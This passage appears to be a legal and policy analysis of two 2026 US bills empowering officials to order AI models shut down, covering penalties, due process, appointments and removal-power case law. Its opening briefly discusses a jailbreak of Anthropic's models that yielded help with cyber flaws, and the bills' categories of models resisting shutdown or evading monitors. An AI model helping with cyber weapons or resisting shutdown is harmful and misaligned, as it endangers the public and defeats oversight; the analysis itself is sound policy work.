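The jailbreak that led Commerce to restrict Anthropic's models would be a poor fit for the AI Kill Switch Act. Amazon's researchers found it, so the testing exclusion may apply. The model did not resist a shutdown or hide from its monitors, and no deaths or large losses followed. The nearest category is again loss of control, because the bill's examples include a system behaving contrary to its developer's instructions in a "high-stakes context". A Secretary determined to act could rely on that phrase. But a jailbroken model normally pursues its user's goal rather than its own, and the bill has no clear category for misuse that has not yet caused serious damage.

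Help with a cyber weapon is the kind of risk the FRONTIER Act covers. The dispute would be about whether the help was already publicly available, since Anthropic said that the flaws were known and that other models could find them. The bill excludes information that the public can get in similar form "from a source other than a foundation model", the bill's term for a broadly trained, general-purpose AI model. Published descriptions of the flaws would therefore help Anthropic, but other models' ability to find them would not. Another part of the definition covers only assistance "that is not publicly available" and doesn't limit the source, so Anthropic could make its argument about other models there.

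Commerce would also have had to connect one jailbreak to a possible disaster on the scale the bill requires, which looks difficult on the public evidence from June, especially for a final order. A provisional order needs only a "preliminary determination", and the Secretary could have issued such an order that evening after explaining in writing why there was no time for notice. Anthropic would have received the conditions for lifting the order with the order itself, and Congress would have received a copy within three days. But the dispute would probably have ended the same way, since a company and a department that can settle in 18 days have little reason to wait perhaps 40 days for a ruling from a hearing.

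### What it would cost to defy an order

A developer with revenue running at $65 billion a year takes in about $178 million a day. The AI Kill Switch Act's maximum penalty of $20 million a day is about 11% of that, and the FRONTIER Act's $10 million is about 6%. If an order cut off most of its sales, the company would lose more by obeying than by paying either penalty. But if the order covered only a minor model earning less than $20 million a day, the AI Kill Switch Act's maximum penalty would exceed the revenue from keeping the model running.

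The FRONTIER Act sets its penalty per violation. The bill counts each day separately but does not otherwise define a violation. If a company kept three banned models running, a court might count three violations a day, or $30 million. It would take 18 violations a day for the penalty to exceed this company's daily revenue. A penalty set as a share of daily revenue would avoid the uncertainty and would not need updating as companies grew.

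The FRONTIER Act also lets the Attorney General ask a court to enforce an order. The court must grant that request once the government shows that someone has broken the order or is about to, and anyone who then disobeys is in contempt of court. People who wilfully violate an order, or direct others to, could go to prison for up to 10 years, which an executive cannot treat as a business expense the way they can a fine. The AI Kill Switch Act has no criminal penalty, though Homeland Security could refer a violation to the Attorney General for a civil suit.

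That bill also contains a grace period that its drafters may not have meant to apply to emergencies. A violation caused by a "technical defect" does not count as a violation if the company corrects the defect within 30 days of discovering it. If a shutdown mechanism fails when the Secretary orders its use, that failure is a technical defect. As written, the bill could therefore let a company leave a dangerous system running for weeks while it repaired the mechanism, and owe nothing. The grace period makes sense for paperwork and routine maintenance of the mechanism, but the bill could exclude emergency orders from it.

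### Acting before a hearing

The Fifth Amendment forbids the federal government to take property without due process of law, which usually means some kind of hearing first. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the Supreme Court said that judges decide how much process is enough by weighing what the private party stands to lose against the government's interest, including the burden of more procedure. They also consider how likely the existing procedure is to produce a mistake, and how much a further safeguard would help. The Court allowed officials to stop a man's disability benefits before a full hearing, partly because he could have one later.

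A developer under a shutdown order could lose far more than a benefit claimant, but the danger to others could also be far greater. The chance of a mistake is considerable, because evaluators still disagree about what a given test result means. A judge applying *Mathews* would therefore probably accept an order without a prior hearing in a real emergency, but look closely at how the company could challenge it the next day.

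The closest precedent is *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining* (1981), in which the Supreme Court upheld a law that let inspectors stop dangerous surface coal mining at once. Under that law, an operator could ask for temporary relief and get an answer within five days, and an order to stop mining expired after 30 days unless the government held a hearing. The FRONTIER Act's procedure is similar but slower.

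*FDIC v. Mallen* (1988) suggests that the slower schedule is acceptable. Federal bank regulators had suspended a bank president after a grand jury indicted him, and the law allowed them up to 90 days to give him a decision. The Court upheld the suspension but warned that at some point delay would become unconstitutional. It also relied on the indictment, because it meant an independent body had already found probable cause. An AI developer would not have been indicted, but a referral from an independent verification organisation could serve a similar purpose, so a Secretary who has one should attach it to the order.

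The AI Kill Switch Act is much more exposed to legal challenge. It gives the company 48 hours to write to the official who issued the order, and that official may refuse by not replying. The company would never get a hearing at which to question the evidence about its model. It could go to the federal appeals court in Washington, but that court works from a written record and does not hear witnesses. The same court held in *Ralls v. CFIUS* (2014) that a company had a right to see and answer the unclassified evidence behind a presidential order to give up its wind farms. The bill gives the company no access to the evidence. Judges might save the law by requiring the department to disclose it, but a drafter could add both disclosure and a hearing in one paragraph.

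The FRONTIER Act may go too far the other way by requiring more disclosure than *Ralls* did. At the hearing, the Secretary must give the developer "all information" that the Secretary relied on, with no exception for classified material. A Secretary whose best evidence came from an intelligence agency would have to reveal it or try to justify the order without it.

Its larger weakness is that the developer cannot get ordinary court review until there is a final order. If the Secretary lets a provisional order lapse after 45 days, the developer may never get a ruling on whether the evidence was good enough. The exception for constitutional claims does not clearly cover a claim that the Secretary used a valid power to punish a critic. A judge would probably hear that claim anyway, because courts usually require very explicit language before they conclude that Congress has barred review of a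 constitutional claim. The bill would still be safer if it expressly allowed such claims.

### Fines without a jury

The Seventh Amendment gives a right to a jury in the kinds of civil cases that English common-law courts once heard. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Supreme Court held that the Securities and Exchange Commission could not fine someone for securities fraud in its own tribunal. Fraud was an old common-law claim, and the fines were meant to punish, which was traditionally a job for courts.

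The AI Kill Switch Act lets the Secretary of Homeland Security impose fines after an internal hearing. These fines also look like punishment, because the Secretary must consider how much the company was to blame and whether it had broken the law before. The government's best defense is *Atlas Roofing* (1977), in which the Court let an agency fine employers for breaking new workplace safety rules. Disobeying an AI shutdown order, like breaking those rules, has no obvious common-law equivalent. But the *Jarkesy* majority read *Atlas Roofing* narrowly, and a company facing daily fines of $20 million would have good reason to test in court how far it still applies. If the government lost, it could no longer impose the fines but could still order a shutdown.

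Under the FRONTIER Act, the Attorney General would have to sue in federal court to collect a penalty, and a jury could decide whether the developer broke the order. The developer could not challenge the validity of a final order in that case. This design is constitutionally safer, but the Commerce Secretary could not collect a penalty if the Attorney General declined to sue.

### Shutdown orders as censorship

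A developer might also argue that its model's answers are speech, and that an order suspending the model is censorship in advance. The Supreme Court has not decided whether the output of an AI model is protected speech. Some lower courts have protected computer code as speech, but in 2025 a federal judge in Florida declined to treat a chatbot's output as speech at an early stage of a case about a teenager's death. Users may have their own claim, because they use these models to write and to find information.

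The government can defend an order without winning that argument. In *TikTok v. Garland* (2025), the Court assumed that forcing the app's sale or closure raised a First Amendment question, but upheld the law because its purpose was to protect Americans' data from China, not to suppress particular opinions. In *Arcara v. Cloud Books* (1986), it let officials close a bookshop that customers were using for prostitution, because the law targeted prostitution rather than bookselling. This reasoning fits an order against agents that break into computers well, but is a weaker fit for an order to stop a model from explaining how to make a weapon, because the danger there comes from the content of the explanation.

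The motive behind an order matters as much as its subject. Judges tend to prefer narrow orders, but an order that cut off only a campaign group would invite a claim of censorship. Neither bill forbids officials to consider the political views of a developer or customer. A clause forbidding this would add little to what the Constitution already requires, but it would give companies a specific provision to cite and career staff a reason to refuse politically motivated orders.

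### The critics and the replies

Adam Thierer, a technology-policy analyst who has long argued against precautionary regulation, objects that officials could misuse a government kill switch and that it would create a false baseline of safety. The objection about misuse applies especially to the AI Kill Switch Act, because its orders require no advance notice and never expire. The FRONTIER Act's deadlines and written findings would make misuse harder to sustain, though a Secretary could still do considerable damage in 45 days.

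Thierer also objects that an off switch can encourage complacency, because customers and officials may assume a system is safe if the company can show that the switch works. The switch does nothing about copies of the model that others already have, or about harm that happens before anyone notices. This is a good argument against relying on a shutdown power alone, but a weaker one against having the power, which can still be useful alongside other safeguards.

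The sponsors have mostly replied by stressing how limited the bills are. Lieu calls his "a common sense idea". Jay Obernolte, the California Republican who sponsored the FRONTIER Act with Trahan, says it focuses on the largest developers and gives them clear rules without undermining American innovation, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The bill's audits do focus on the largest developers, but section 8 has no revenue threshold and could reach a small company that had trained one very large model.

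Supporters also deny that the FRONTIER Act was a hasty response to the breach. In a statement published by Rep. Lori Trahan's office, Daniel Parshall of the Canary Institute for AI Policy said it "wasn't a panic bill scribbled over a weekend" and pointed out that the sponsors had spent seven weeks revising a public draft. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which also advocates regulation, objected in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* that whistleblowers would have no channel for reporting violations. This is a practical gap in an emergency power, because an employee may know about a dangerous model weeks before the Secretary does.

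### Where the bills stood in early December 2026

The AI Kill Switch Act was still in committee at the end of November. Lieu said on 9 November that Congress could pass it in the lame-duck session, between the election and the start of the next Congress, according to Broadband Breakfast. In *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring expected any lame-duck action on AI to concern chip exports.

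Trahan published a summary of a revised FRONTIER Act on 19 November and said the full text would follow, in an announcement carried by Targeted News Service. The text had not appeared by the end of the month. According to Lau and colleagues, Politico reported that the revision would leave stricter state laws in place, expand incident reporting and add audits of AI systems that help build their successors. None of these changes concerns the triggers or time limits in section 8, but nobody can be sure the revision leaves those unchanged until the full text is out.

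Lieu becomes chair of the House Democratic caucus in January, which will help him get a vote on a new version of the bill. Nathaniel Moran, his Republican co-sponsor, is one of the three chairs of a new House caucus on AI safety. Democrats will hold at least 259 of the 435 House seats and 56 of the 100 Senate seats. They would still need four Republican senators to end debate on a bill. Overriding a veto by President Trump would take 11 Republican senators and about 30 House Republicans.

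## Choosing and appointing the official who gives the order

Both bills give a cabinet secretary the power to issue the order, but a drafter could instead choose a lower official, a commission or a court. The choice affects how quickly the government can issue an order and how easily a hostile administration can prevent one. It also determines how the government must appoint the person who signs the order. A company that finds a mistake in the appointment may get the order thrown out, however dangerous its model is.

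### Who could sign

A cabinet secretary needs nobody else's vote and can act in an evening, as Lutnick did in June. Secretaries also have lawyers, investigators and access to intelligence. But presidents choose people who share their priorities, and rarely choose them for their knowledge of AI. The Commerce Secretary is also responsible for promoting American industry, so an order against a leading AI company would conflict with much of the job. The Homeland Security Secretary has less of that conflict, but AI is a small concern in a department that also runs border control and airport screening.

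The AI Kill Switch Act brings more people into the decision. The Secretary must act "through the Director", which almost certainly means the head of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), because the bill adds the power to that agency's part of the Homeland Security Act. The Secretary must also consult the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence, who cannot veto an order, though either could delay one by replying slowly.

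A technical official who runs an office of evaluators could act as fast as a cabinet secretary and would understand the evidence better. The official might already have read months of incident reports when the emergency came. But the official's political standing would be weak, because a secretary can overrule or replace a subordinate with little publicity, whereas a president who fires a cabinet member makes national news.

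A commission is slower than a single official because several members have to read the evidence and vote. Having members from both parties can make an order look less partisan, and may make the commission harder to recruit into a campaign against one company. The main reason to choose a commission used to be that its members were protected from dismissal, but the Supreme Court removed that protection for most commissions in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026).

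The law could also require a department to apply to a federal judge, who can grant a temporary restraining order within hours and without hearing the other side. Judges have life tenure and resist pressure best, though they usually know little about AI and depend on the parties' experts. They also cannot start a case, so they cannot act if a new administration never applies. Unless the law also lets someone outside the administration apply, this option protects developers from a bad order much better than it protects the public when the government fails to seek a necessary one.

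### Officers and employees

The Appointments Clause, in Article II of the Constitution, governs how the federal government fills posts with real power. The President nominates "Officers of the United States" and the Senate confirms them. For "inferior" officers, Congress may instead give the power to appoint to the President alone, a court or the head of a department. The clause does not apply to ordinary employees.

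In *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976), the Supreme Court defined an officer as someone who exercises "significant authority" under federal law. Congress had let its own leaders choose four of the six voting members of the Federal Election Commission. The Court held that a commission chosen that way could not write binding rules or bring enforcement cases. Under this ruling, the opposition's leaders in Congress could recommend members of an AI commission but not appoint them, so Congress could not use such appointments to preserve a shutdown power under a hostile president.

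In *Lucia v. SEC* (2018), the Supreme Court held that administrative law judges at the Securities and Exchange Commission were officers under the Constitution. They held permanent posts created by law, took testimony and ruled on evidence, even though the commission could review their decisions. Their appointments were invalid because agency staff had chosen them. The FRONTIER Act lets the Commerce Secretary designate a hearing officer when a developer contests an order. If that becomes a permanent post, the Secretary should personally sign the appointment.

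Advisers can become officers when Congress makes their advice binding. The US Preventive Services Task Force, a panel of 16 volunteer medical experts, only made recommendations until 2010, when the Affordable Care Act required most health insurers to cover the services it rated highly. In the lawsuit that followed, the government first argued that the members were still employees rather than officers, but dropped that claim on appeal, according to The Regulatory Review's *Expert Officers Under Political Supervision* (2025). The same could happen to the FRONTIER Act's independent verification organisations, which currently only refer a dangerous model to the Secretary. If the Act made their findings trigger an order automatically, a company could argue that the organisations were exercising government power without a valid appointment.

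### Principal and inferior officers

A principal officer must have Senate confirmation. The Supreme Court made an early attempt to distinguish principal from inferior officers in *Morrison v. Olson* (1988), using a list of factors. It found that an independent counsel, a prosecutor appointed by judges to investigate senior officials, was an inferior officer because the Attorney General could remove her for good cause and her job was limited in scope and time.

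*Edmond v. United States* (1997) replaced the list with a simpler test, which defines an inferior officer as one whose work a Senate-confirmed official directs and supervises. In *United States v. Arthrex* (2021), the Court applied this test to patent judges appointed by the Commerce Secretary. The judges could cancel a patent and nobody above them could reverse the decision, which the Court held was too much power for an inferior officer. The Court kept the judges but gave the director of the Patent Office authority to review their rulings.

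The medical panel's case reached the Court as *Kennedy v. Braidwood Management, Inc* (2025). The justices held, six to three, that the members were inferior officers and that the Health Secretary could appoint them. They reasoned that the Secretary could remove members at will and could block a recommendation during the year or more before it bound insurers. Harvard Law Review's *Kennedy v. Braidwood Management, Inc* criticizes the Court for leaving unclear how the two kinds of control interact. A drafter can avoid this problem by providing for both at-will removal and the power to block decisions before they take effect.

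### The Under Secretary for AI Security

The FRONTIER Act's Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would write the rules for developers' safety frameworks, license the verification organisations and raise the thresholds that decide which models the law covers. These are significant powers, and the sponsors' summary from Rep. Lori Trahan's office calls the Under Secretary "a new officer". The Commerce Secretary would appoint the Under Secretary without Senate confirmation, so the appointment is valid only if the Under Secretary is an inferior officer.

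The shutdown power raises no appointment problem, because the Under Secretary does not hold it. The Secretary must consult the Under Secretary before making a finding, but the bill provides that the order does not require the Under Secretary's agreement. The two cabinet secretaries who would sign orders are clearly principal officers, and the Senate must confirm them.

The rules and licences are less straightforward. The bill assigns them to the Under Secretary and does not mention review by the Secretary, so a company could compare the Under Secretary to the patent judges whose decisions no superior could review. The government would have two good answers. First, the bill puts no limit on dismissal, and the Supreme Court presumes that a department head who appoints an officer can remove that officer at will. Second, a 1950 reorganisation plan transferred the functions of the Commerce Department's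 other officers, with some exceptions, to the Secretary. In *Braidwood*, the Court read a similar plan for the health department as covering powers that Congress created decades later.

The Under Secretary is therefore very likely an inferior officer. Even if a court disagreed, it would probably follow *Arthrex* and let the Secretary review the Under Secretary's decisions, leaving the office in place. Adding one sentence that gives the Secretary this power would settle the matter now.

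A company might also argue that a line in a list of definitions does not create an office. The Constitution requires that Congress establish offices by law, and in July 2024 a federal judge in Florida dismissed a prosecution of Donald Trump because she found that no statute had created the special prosecutor's post. The FRONTIER Act is less open to this argument because it names the post, specifies who appoints its holder and assigns it duties. In *Braidwood*, the Court accepted a statute that required an agency director to "convene" a panel, though Berry and Brandt, in *Kennedy v. Braidwood Management*, describe as unexpected the debate over what counts as vesting an appointment by law. A June draft from the House Science Committee (2026) avoids the argument about definitions with a full section that establishes a Center for AI Security and Innovation and gives the Commerce Secretary 60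 days to set it up.

Commerce's other under secretaries need Senate confirmation. The difference probably arose because an earlier draft of the bill gave most of these duties to the director of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, whom the Secretary also appoints. That post can change hands quickly. In April 2026 the department withdrew its choice of Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, and selected Chris Fall, an official from the first Trump administration, according to The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (2026). Fall left a few months later. Confirmation would have required a public hearing each time, but it might also have left the post empty for longer.

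### Letting the expert decide first

*Braidwood* also offers a better division of labour than either bill. The Court said Congress may provide for an "impartial decision by a panel of experts", followed by a final decision for which a politically accountable officer takes responsibility. A shutdown law could let the Under Secretary issue the provisional order and require the Secretary to sign and publish any decision to cancel it. A Secretary who disliked the law would then have to cancel an order publicly, whereas under the FRONTIER Act he or she could just never issue one.

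If drafters worry more about political shutdowns, they could require the Under Secretary's agreement before the Secretary acts. This should also be constitutional, because the Court has never required that a superior be able to force an inferior officer to act against a private party. Under both designs, a new Secretary could get around the safeguard by replacing the Under Secretary with someone more compliant, so the law should require the department to tell Congress of any such change at once and give its reasons.

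### Acting officials and invalid orders

When a Senate-confirmed post becomes vacant, the Federal Vacancies Reform Act of 1998 governs who may fill it temporarily. The "first assistant", usually the deputy, takes over by default. The President may instead choose another Senate-confirmed official or a senior employee of the same agency. An acting official can normally serve for 210 days, or 300 if the post was vacant around a new president's inauguration, and for longer while a nomination is pending.

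In 2025 the Trump administration tried to keep several US attorneys, the chief federal prosecutors in their districts, in office without Senate confirmation. Judges in at least five districts ruled against it. In New Jersey, Judge Matthew Brann held on 21 August 2025 that Alina Habba was serving unlawfully. A federal appeals court agreed on 1 December, finding that only a first assistant already in place when the vacancy arises automatically becomes the acting US attorney. Habba resigned a week later. The indictments in those cases stood because other prosecutors with valid authority could continue the prosecutions.

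In Virginia, by contrast, Judge Cameron Currie dismissed the indictments of James Comey, the former FBI director, and Letitia James, New York's attorney general, on 24 November 2025. Currie held that Lindsey Halligan, who had personally obtained both indictments, had been invalidly appointed. The government could bring the cases again if the law still allowed it. On 8 January 2026, a judge in northern New York cancelled two subpoenas to James's office because John Sarcone, the prosecutor who had requested them, was serving unlawfully.

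A shutdown order is more like Halligan's indictments than Habba's cases, because it depends on one official's signature. In November 2020, a federal judge in New York found that Chad Wolf was not lawfully the acting Secretary of Homeland Security and refused to give effect to the limits he had placed on a programme for young immigrants. If Wolf had signed a shutdown order under the AI Kill Switch Act, the company would have had a strong case against it, whatever the risks of its model.

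The remedy for an invalid appointment depends on when somebody objects. In *Buckley*, the Court left the commission's past actions in force. But under *Ryder v. United States* (1995), a person who objects in time is entitled to a remedy, which in *Lucia* was a new hearing before a different official. A properly appointed superior can sometimes ratify the earlier decision. The Health Secretary tried to fix the medical panel's appointments in a similar way in June 2023, by ratifying them and reappointing the members. The Vacancies Act forbids ratification if someone violated the Act by performing a duty that a statute reserves to one officer alone. The FRONTIER Act places the power to issue orders "in the Secretary", so a court might well treat that power as reserved to the Secretary.

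The Secretary could try to issue a new order, but a developer could argue that the void order counts as the first under the bill's bar on repeat provisional orders. The government would answer that a void order never counted, and it should probably win, but the dispute could delay the new order by days in an emergency. The bill should state that the bar does not apply when a court sets an order aside because of who signed it.

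### Vacancies, delay and lost quorums

The Commerce Secretary has a reasonable backup in Deputy Secretary Paul Dabbar, who could step in as acting secretary. The Senate confirmed him by 56 votes to 40, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Paul Dabbar Confirmed as Commerce Deputy Secretary*. The Under Secretary for AI Security would have no such backup, because the Vacancies Act covers only posts that require Senate confirmation and the FRONTIER Act names no deputy.

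If the post of Under Secretary is empty, the Secretary cannot carry out the required consultation, and a developer could challenge a final order on that ground. The largest developers would not have to hire a verification organisation until a year after the Under Secretary first licensed one with room for clients, so an administration that never filled the post could also prevent the outside warnings. Letting a named deputy perform all of the Under Secretary's duties would solve both problems.

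Senate confirmation takes anything from weeks to more than a year. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce bureau that sent the June letter, waited 38 days in early 2025, according to the American Institute of Physics profile *Jeffrey Kessler*. Arvind Raman, the department's under secretary for standards and technology, waited longer. ExecutiveGov, a news site on federal appointments, reports that the President nominated him in October and that the Senate later approved him as part of a group, by 46 votes to 45. CISA had no confirmed director for most of 2025, and in January 2026 the Senate returned the President's nominee without a vote.

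The delays could get worse in 2027. With Democrats holding 56 Senate seats, even a Trump nominee supported by every Republican will need six Democratic votes and the Vice President's tie-breaking vote. Senators who want a shutdown power might block a nominee they consider too relaxed about AI, but that could leave the job to an acting official who has the same views and has not had a confirmation hearing.

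A commission can lose its power to decide cases if too few members remain. The National Labor Relations Board has five seats and needs three members to decide cases. On 27 January 2025, President Trump dismissed one of the three members then serving. Court rulings briefly put her back, but the board went most of the year without a quorum, and by September it had only one member. Staff could still investigate complaints and run workplace elections, but nobody could decide appeals. The Senate restored the quorum on 18 December by confirming two new members.

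The board could not have continued with two members. In *New Process Steel v. NLRB* (2010), the Supreme Court held that an earlier two-member board had lacked authority, which cast doubt on nearly 600 decisions. An AI commission without a quorum could not issue an emergency order. A drafter who still prefers a commission should let its chair, or any remaining member, issue a short-term order alone, and state that this power continues when there is no quorum.

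### Terms, party balance, qualifications and deputies

If an official's fixed term runs past the next inauguration, the new president inherits that official but may be able to dismiss them. In *Parsons v. United States* (1897), the Supreme Court held that a president could dismiss a federal prosecutor before his four-year term was up, and *Braidwood* confirms that Congress must use very clear language to limit dismissal. Calling the official "independent" is not enough. A fixed term by itself raises little constitutional doubt, but it can create vacancies. One labour board seat emptied in August 2025 because the member's term ended and the law had no holdover clause, which would have let him stay until a successor arrived.

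Party-balance rules typically cap how many commissioners may come from one party. Some lawyers think these caps interfere with the President's power to choose officers. Courts have not settled the question, and in 1993 the federal appeals court in Washington declined to decide it in a case involving the Federal Election Commission. A cap also does not guarantee that both parties are represented, because the President does not have to fill the other party's seats. The Federal Trade Commission may have no more than three members from one party, but after the President dismissed its two Democrats in March 2025, it had only Republicans. Requiring members of both parties for a quorum would prevent one-party decisions, but it would also let a president disable the commission by leaving seats empty.

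Congress can set qualifications for an office, as long as they are not so narrow that they nearly name the person. After Hurricane Katrina, it required the head of the Federal Emergency Management Agency to have experience of managing emergencies and at least five years of executive leadership. President George W. Bush signed the law but objected that the requirement excluded many well-qualified people. Acting appointments can get around such rules. David Richardson, who ran the agency for about six months in 2025 without confirmation, had no background in disaster management. Any qualifications for the Under Secretary should therefore also apply to anyone doing the job temporarily. They are legally safer for this post than for a cabinet post, because they limit the Secretary's choice of an inferior officer rather than the President's choice of a principal officer.

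Naming a deputy in the statute is probably the most useful of these remedies, but the wording has to be exact. The law creating the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau made its deputy director the acting head in the director's "absence or unavailability". When the director resigned in November 2017, his deputy, Leandra English, claimed the job, and President Trump gave it to his budget director, Mick Mulvaney. A federal judge sided with the President, finding that the Vacancies Act still let him choose. A shutdown law should state that the named deputy takes over despite that Act. The President would then object that Congress was forcing an official on him. That argument is serious for a cabinet secretary's post but much weaker for the Under Secretary's.

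## The court cases on firing regulators, 1926 to 2025

A president who can dismiss the official responsible for shutdown orders can usually decide whether that official signs one. In 1814, for example, Postmaster General Gideon Granger made Senator Michael Leib the postmaster of Philadelphia, against President James Madison's known wishes. The law gave the choice to Granger alone, so Leib kept the job, but Madison dismissed Granger. Eight years later, Granger's successor still had the legal right to choose the postmaster at Albany, but he asked for President James Monroe's opinion first and said he would follow it. John Quincy Adams, then Secretary of State, wrote in his diary that after Granger's dismissal he would have done the same. Justice James McReynolds retold the story in 1926, in his dissent from the Supreme Court's first full ruling on the President's power to fire officials.

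Congress uses for-cause protection to limit when a president can fire an official. The president must have a stated reason, usually inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance in office, and a policy disagreement does not count. Officials without this protection serve at will, including the two cabinet secretaries who would sign orders under the 2026 bills. For-cause protection can also make it harder to keep people safe, because it protects officials who are too relaxed about a danger. A new president who wanted to stop a dangerous model could be stuck for years with a commissioner who saw no problem.

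### The early cases

Frank Myers was a postmaster in Portland, Oregon, with a four-year term. Under an 1876 law, the President needed the Senate's consent to remove him. Woodrow Wilson removed him without it in 1920, and Myers sued for $8,838.71 in lost salary. In *Myers v. United States* (1926), the Supreme Court ruled against him 6–3 and held that the consent requirement was unconstitutional. Chief Justice William Howard Taft, himself a former president, reasoned that a president has to execute the laws through subordinates and cannot take responsibility for people the Senate can keep in office.

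Taft went further than the case required. He accepted that the President might have no right to influence officials who decide individual cases after a hearing, but he thought the President could still fire them afterwards for deciding unwisely. He allowed for limits on dismissing inferior officers, provided that Congress let a department head appoint them.

William Humphrey was a member of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which could order a company to stop unfair methods of competition after giving it a hearing. Commissioners had seven-year terms, and the law let the President dismiss them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. President Franklin Roosevelt dismissed Humphrey in October 1933 without alleging any of these, after telling him that their minds did not "go along together" on the commission's work. In *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935), the Supreme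 Court unanimously upheld the restriction on dismissals.

The Court confined *Myers* to "purely executive officers". It described the FTC's work as mainly "quasi-judicial and quasi-legislative", meaning that the commission decided cases and filled in the details of laws, somewhat as courts and legislatures do. Congress wanted that work done independently, and the justices thought an official who could be fired at will "cannot be depended upon to maintain an attitude of independence". An FTC order to stop a business practice resembles a shutdown order issued after a hearing. Under the 1935 reasoning, an AI commission would have had a good claim to the same protection, although an emergency order without a hearing looks much less like a court's work.

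In *Wiener v. United States* (1958), the Supreme Court protected an official from dismissal even though the statute did not mention it. Wiener was one of three members of the War Claims Commission, which decided claims by internees and prisoners of war. President Dwight Eisenhower removed him in 1953 because he wanted "personnel of my own selection", a phrase Roosevelt had used to Humphrey. The justices unanimously found that Congress had set up the commission to decide claims on the evidence, with no review by any other official or court. They concluded that Congress could not have wanted its members to work under threat of dismissal. Since *Braidwood* requires clear language, a drafter should not rely on judges to infer such protection again.

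### The Court narrows the protection

*Bowsher v. Synar* (1986) concerned the Comptroller General, who heads Congress's audit office. A budget law required him to specify spending cuts that the President then had to carry out. Congress could remove him by joint resolution for stated causes, including inefficiency and neglect of duty. The Court held that Congress cannot give executive work to an official whom it can remove, because that official will have reason to obey Congress. The Court applied this rule even though Congress had never removed a Comptroller General. Congress therefore cannot protect a shutdown power from a hostile president by giving it to an official whom it can remove.

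*Morrison v. Olson* (1988) was the high point for limits on dismissal. In October 1973 President Richard Nixon wanted to fire Archibald Cox, the prosecutor investigating the Watergate burglary and its cover-up. The Attorney General resigned rather than do it, and his deputy also refused. The Justice Department's third-ranking official fired Cox, but the public reaction forced Nixon to accept a new prosecutor. Congress later created independent counsels, whom only the Attorney General could dismiss, and only for good cause or incapacity. The Supreme Court upheld this restriction by seven votes to one. Because prosecution is plainly "purely executive" work, the Court dropped that test and asked whether the restriction kept the President from doing his constitutional job. It decided that it did not, because the Attorney General could still remove a counsel for misconduct.

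According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), the *Morrison* majority also remarked that the FTC's powers would now count as executive, at least to some degree. The remark did not affect the outcome in 1988, but it undermined the reasoning of *Humphrey's Executor*, and later justices used it.

In *Free Enterprise Fund v. PCAOB* (2010), the Court considered a board that regulates the auditors of public companies. The Securities and Exchange Commission could remove board members only for serious misconduct or failure to enforce the rules, and everyone in the case assumed that the President could remove the commissioners only for cause. The President therefore could not dismiss board members who did badly, or dismiss the commissioners for keeping them unless that counted as neglect. The Court struck down the board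 members' protection by five votes to four, because the two layers of protection left the President without real control. The board continued, but the commission could now remove its members at will.

*Seila Law v. CFPB* (2020) began when a California law firm refused to hand over documents to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. A single director ran the bureau for a five-year term, and the President could dismiss them only for inefficiency, neglect or malfeasance. The Court struck down this limit on dismissal, five to four, because it left great power over private companies with one person whom neither voters nor the President controlled. The Court said it had recognised only two exceptions to the President's power to dismiss officials at will, one for "multimember expert agencies that do not wield substantial executive power" and one for "inferior officers with limited duties and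 no policymaking or administrative authority". An official who can halt a frontier developer's business would be hard to fit into either exception.

In *Collins v. Yellen* (2021), the Court applied the same rule to the Federal Housing Finance Agency, whose single director the President could dismiss only "for cause". The government did not defend the restriction, so the Court appointed an outside lawyer to do so, who argued that the agency had less power than the consumer bureau. The Court replied that the extent of an agency's power did not decide the question. These rulings helped Joe Biden, a Democrat, who obtained the consumer bureau director's resignation on the day he took office in January 2021 and replaced the housing director on the day of the *Collins* decision.

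*Collins* also limited what a company can gain from this kind of challenge. Shareholders in the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac wanted the Court to undo a deal that had sent most of the companies' profits to the Treasury. The Court refused to treat the agency's actions as void just because the director had unlawful protection from dismissal. A challenger must show that the protection caused harm, for example because a president wanted to fire the official and the law prevented it. A developer fighting a shutdown order would therefore gain much more from a defect in the official's appointment than from an invalid limit on dismissal, since a court could strike down the limit and still leave the order in force.

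### The argument for presidential control

Article II of the Constitution gives "the executive power" to one person, the President. Supporters of presidential control read this as a grant of all the power to carry out federal law, apart from the exceptions the Constitution lists. They also argue, as Taft stressed in *Myers*, that a president cannot carry out the laws alone and must work through subordinates. The Constitution requires the President to "take care that the laws be faithfully executed", and they say he cannot meet that duty if he has to keep people whose judgement or loyalty he no longer trusts. They conclude that Congress cannot limit dismissals, because the Constitution requires the Senate's consent to senior appointments but places no similar limit on removing people.

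This argument is strong on democratic grounds, because voters who dislike how an agency uses its power can replace the President but not a commissioner. If a protected official shut down a popular AI service for a bad reason, a president could truthfully say he could do nothing about it.

McReynolds attacked the first premise by separating the act of dismissal from the rules about it. Hanging a criminal is an executive act, he wrote, but the legislature decides when, where and how it happens. Likewise, the President may do the firing while Congress decides what counts as a reason. *Morrison* suggests a reply to the later premise about faithful execution, since a president who can fire officials for neglect and misconduct can already deal with those who fail to execute the law. He loses only the power to fire people for executing it in a way he dislikes, and the real disagreement is over whether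 the Constitution guarantees him that power.

### The argument for Congress

The opposing argument starts from the fact that the Constitution mentions removing officials only through impeachment. It also lets Congress make all laws "necessary and proper" for carrying out the federal government's powers, and Congress uses this power to create offices and set their duties, pay, qualifications and terms. Defenders of for-cause protection say that Congress can also set the grounds for dismissal. In his *Myers* dissent, Oliver Wendell Holmes argued that Congress can decide who may remove an official because it can create and abolish the office, according to Teaching American History's *Myers v. US*. On this view, the President's duty is to execute the laws as they stand, including the one that protects the official.

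This argument has no clear limit. If Congress may protect an FTC commissioner because it created the commission, it could also protect the Secretary of State, because it created that office too. A new president could then be unable to change his predecessor's foreign policy, a result nearly everyone rejects. The Court tried to set a limit based on the type of work in 1935 and on the effect on the President in 1988, but neither lasted. An official who can halt a major American business in an emergency would be a hard case under either test, because the decision to do so combines technical judgement with national security and economic policy.

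### What early practice shows

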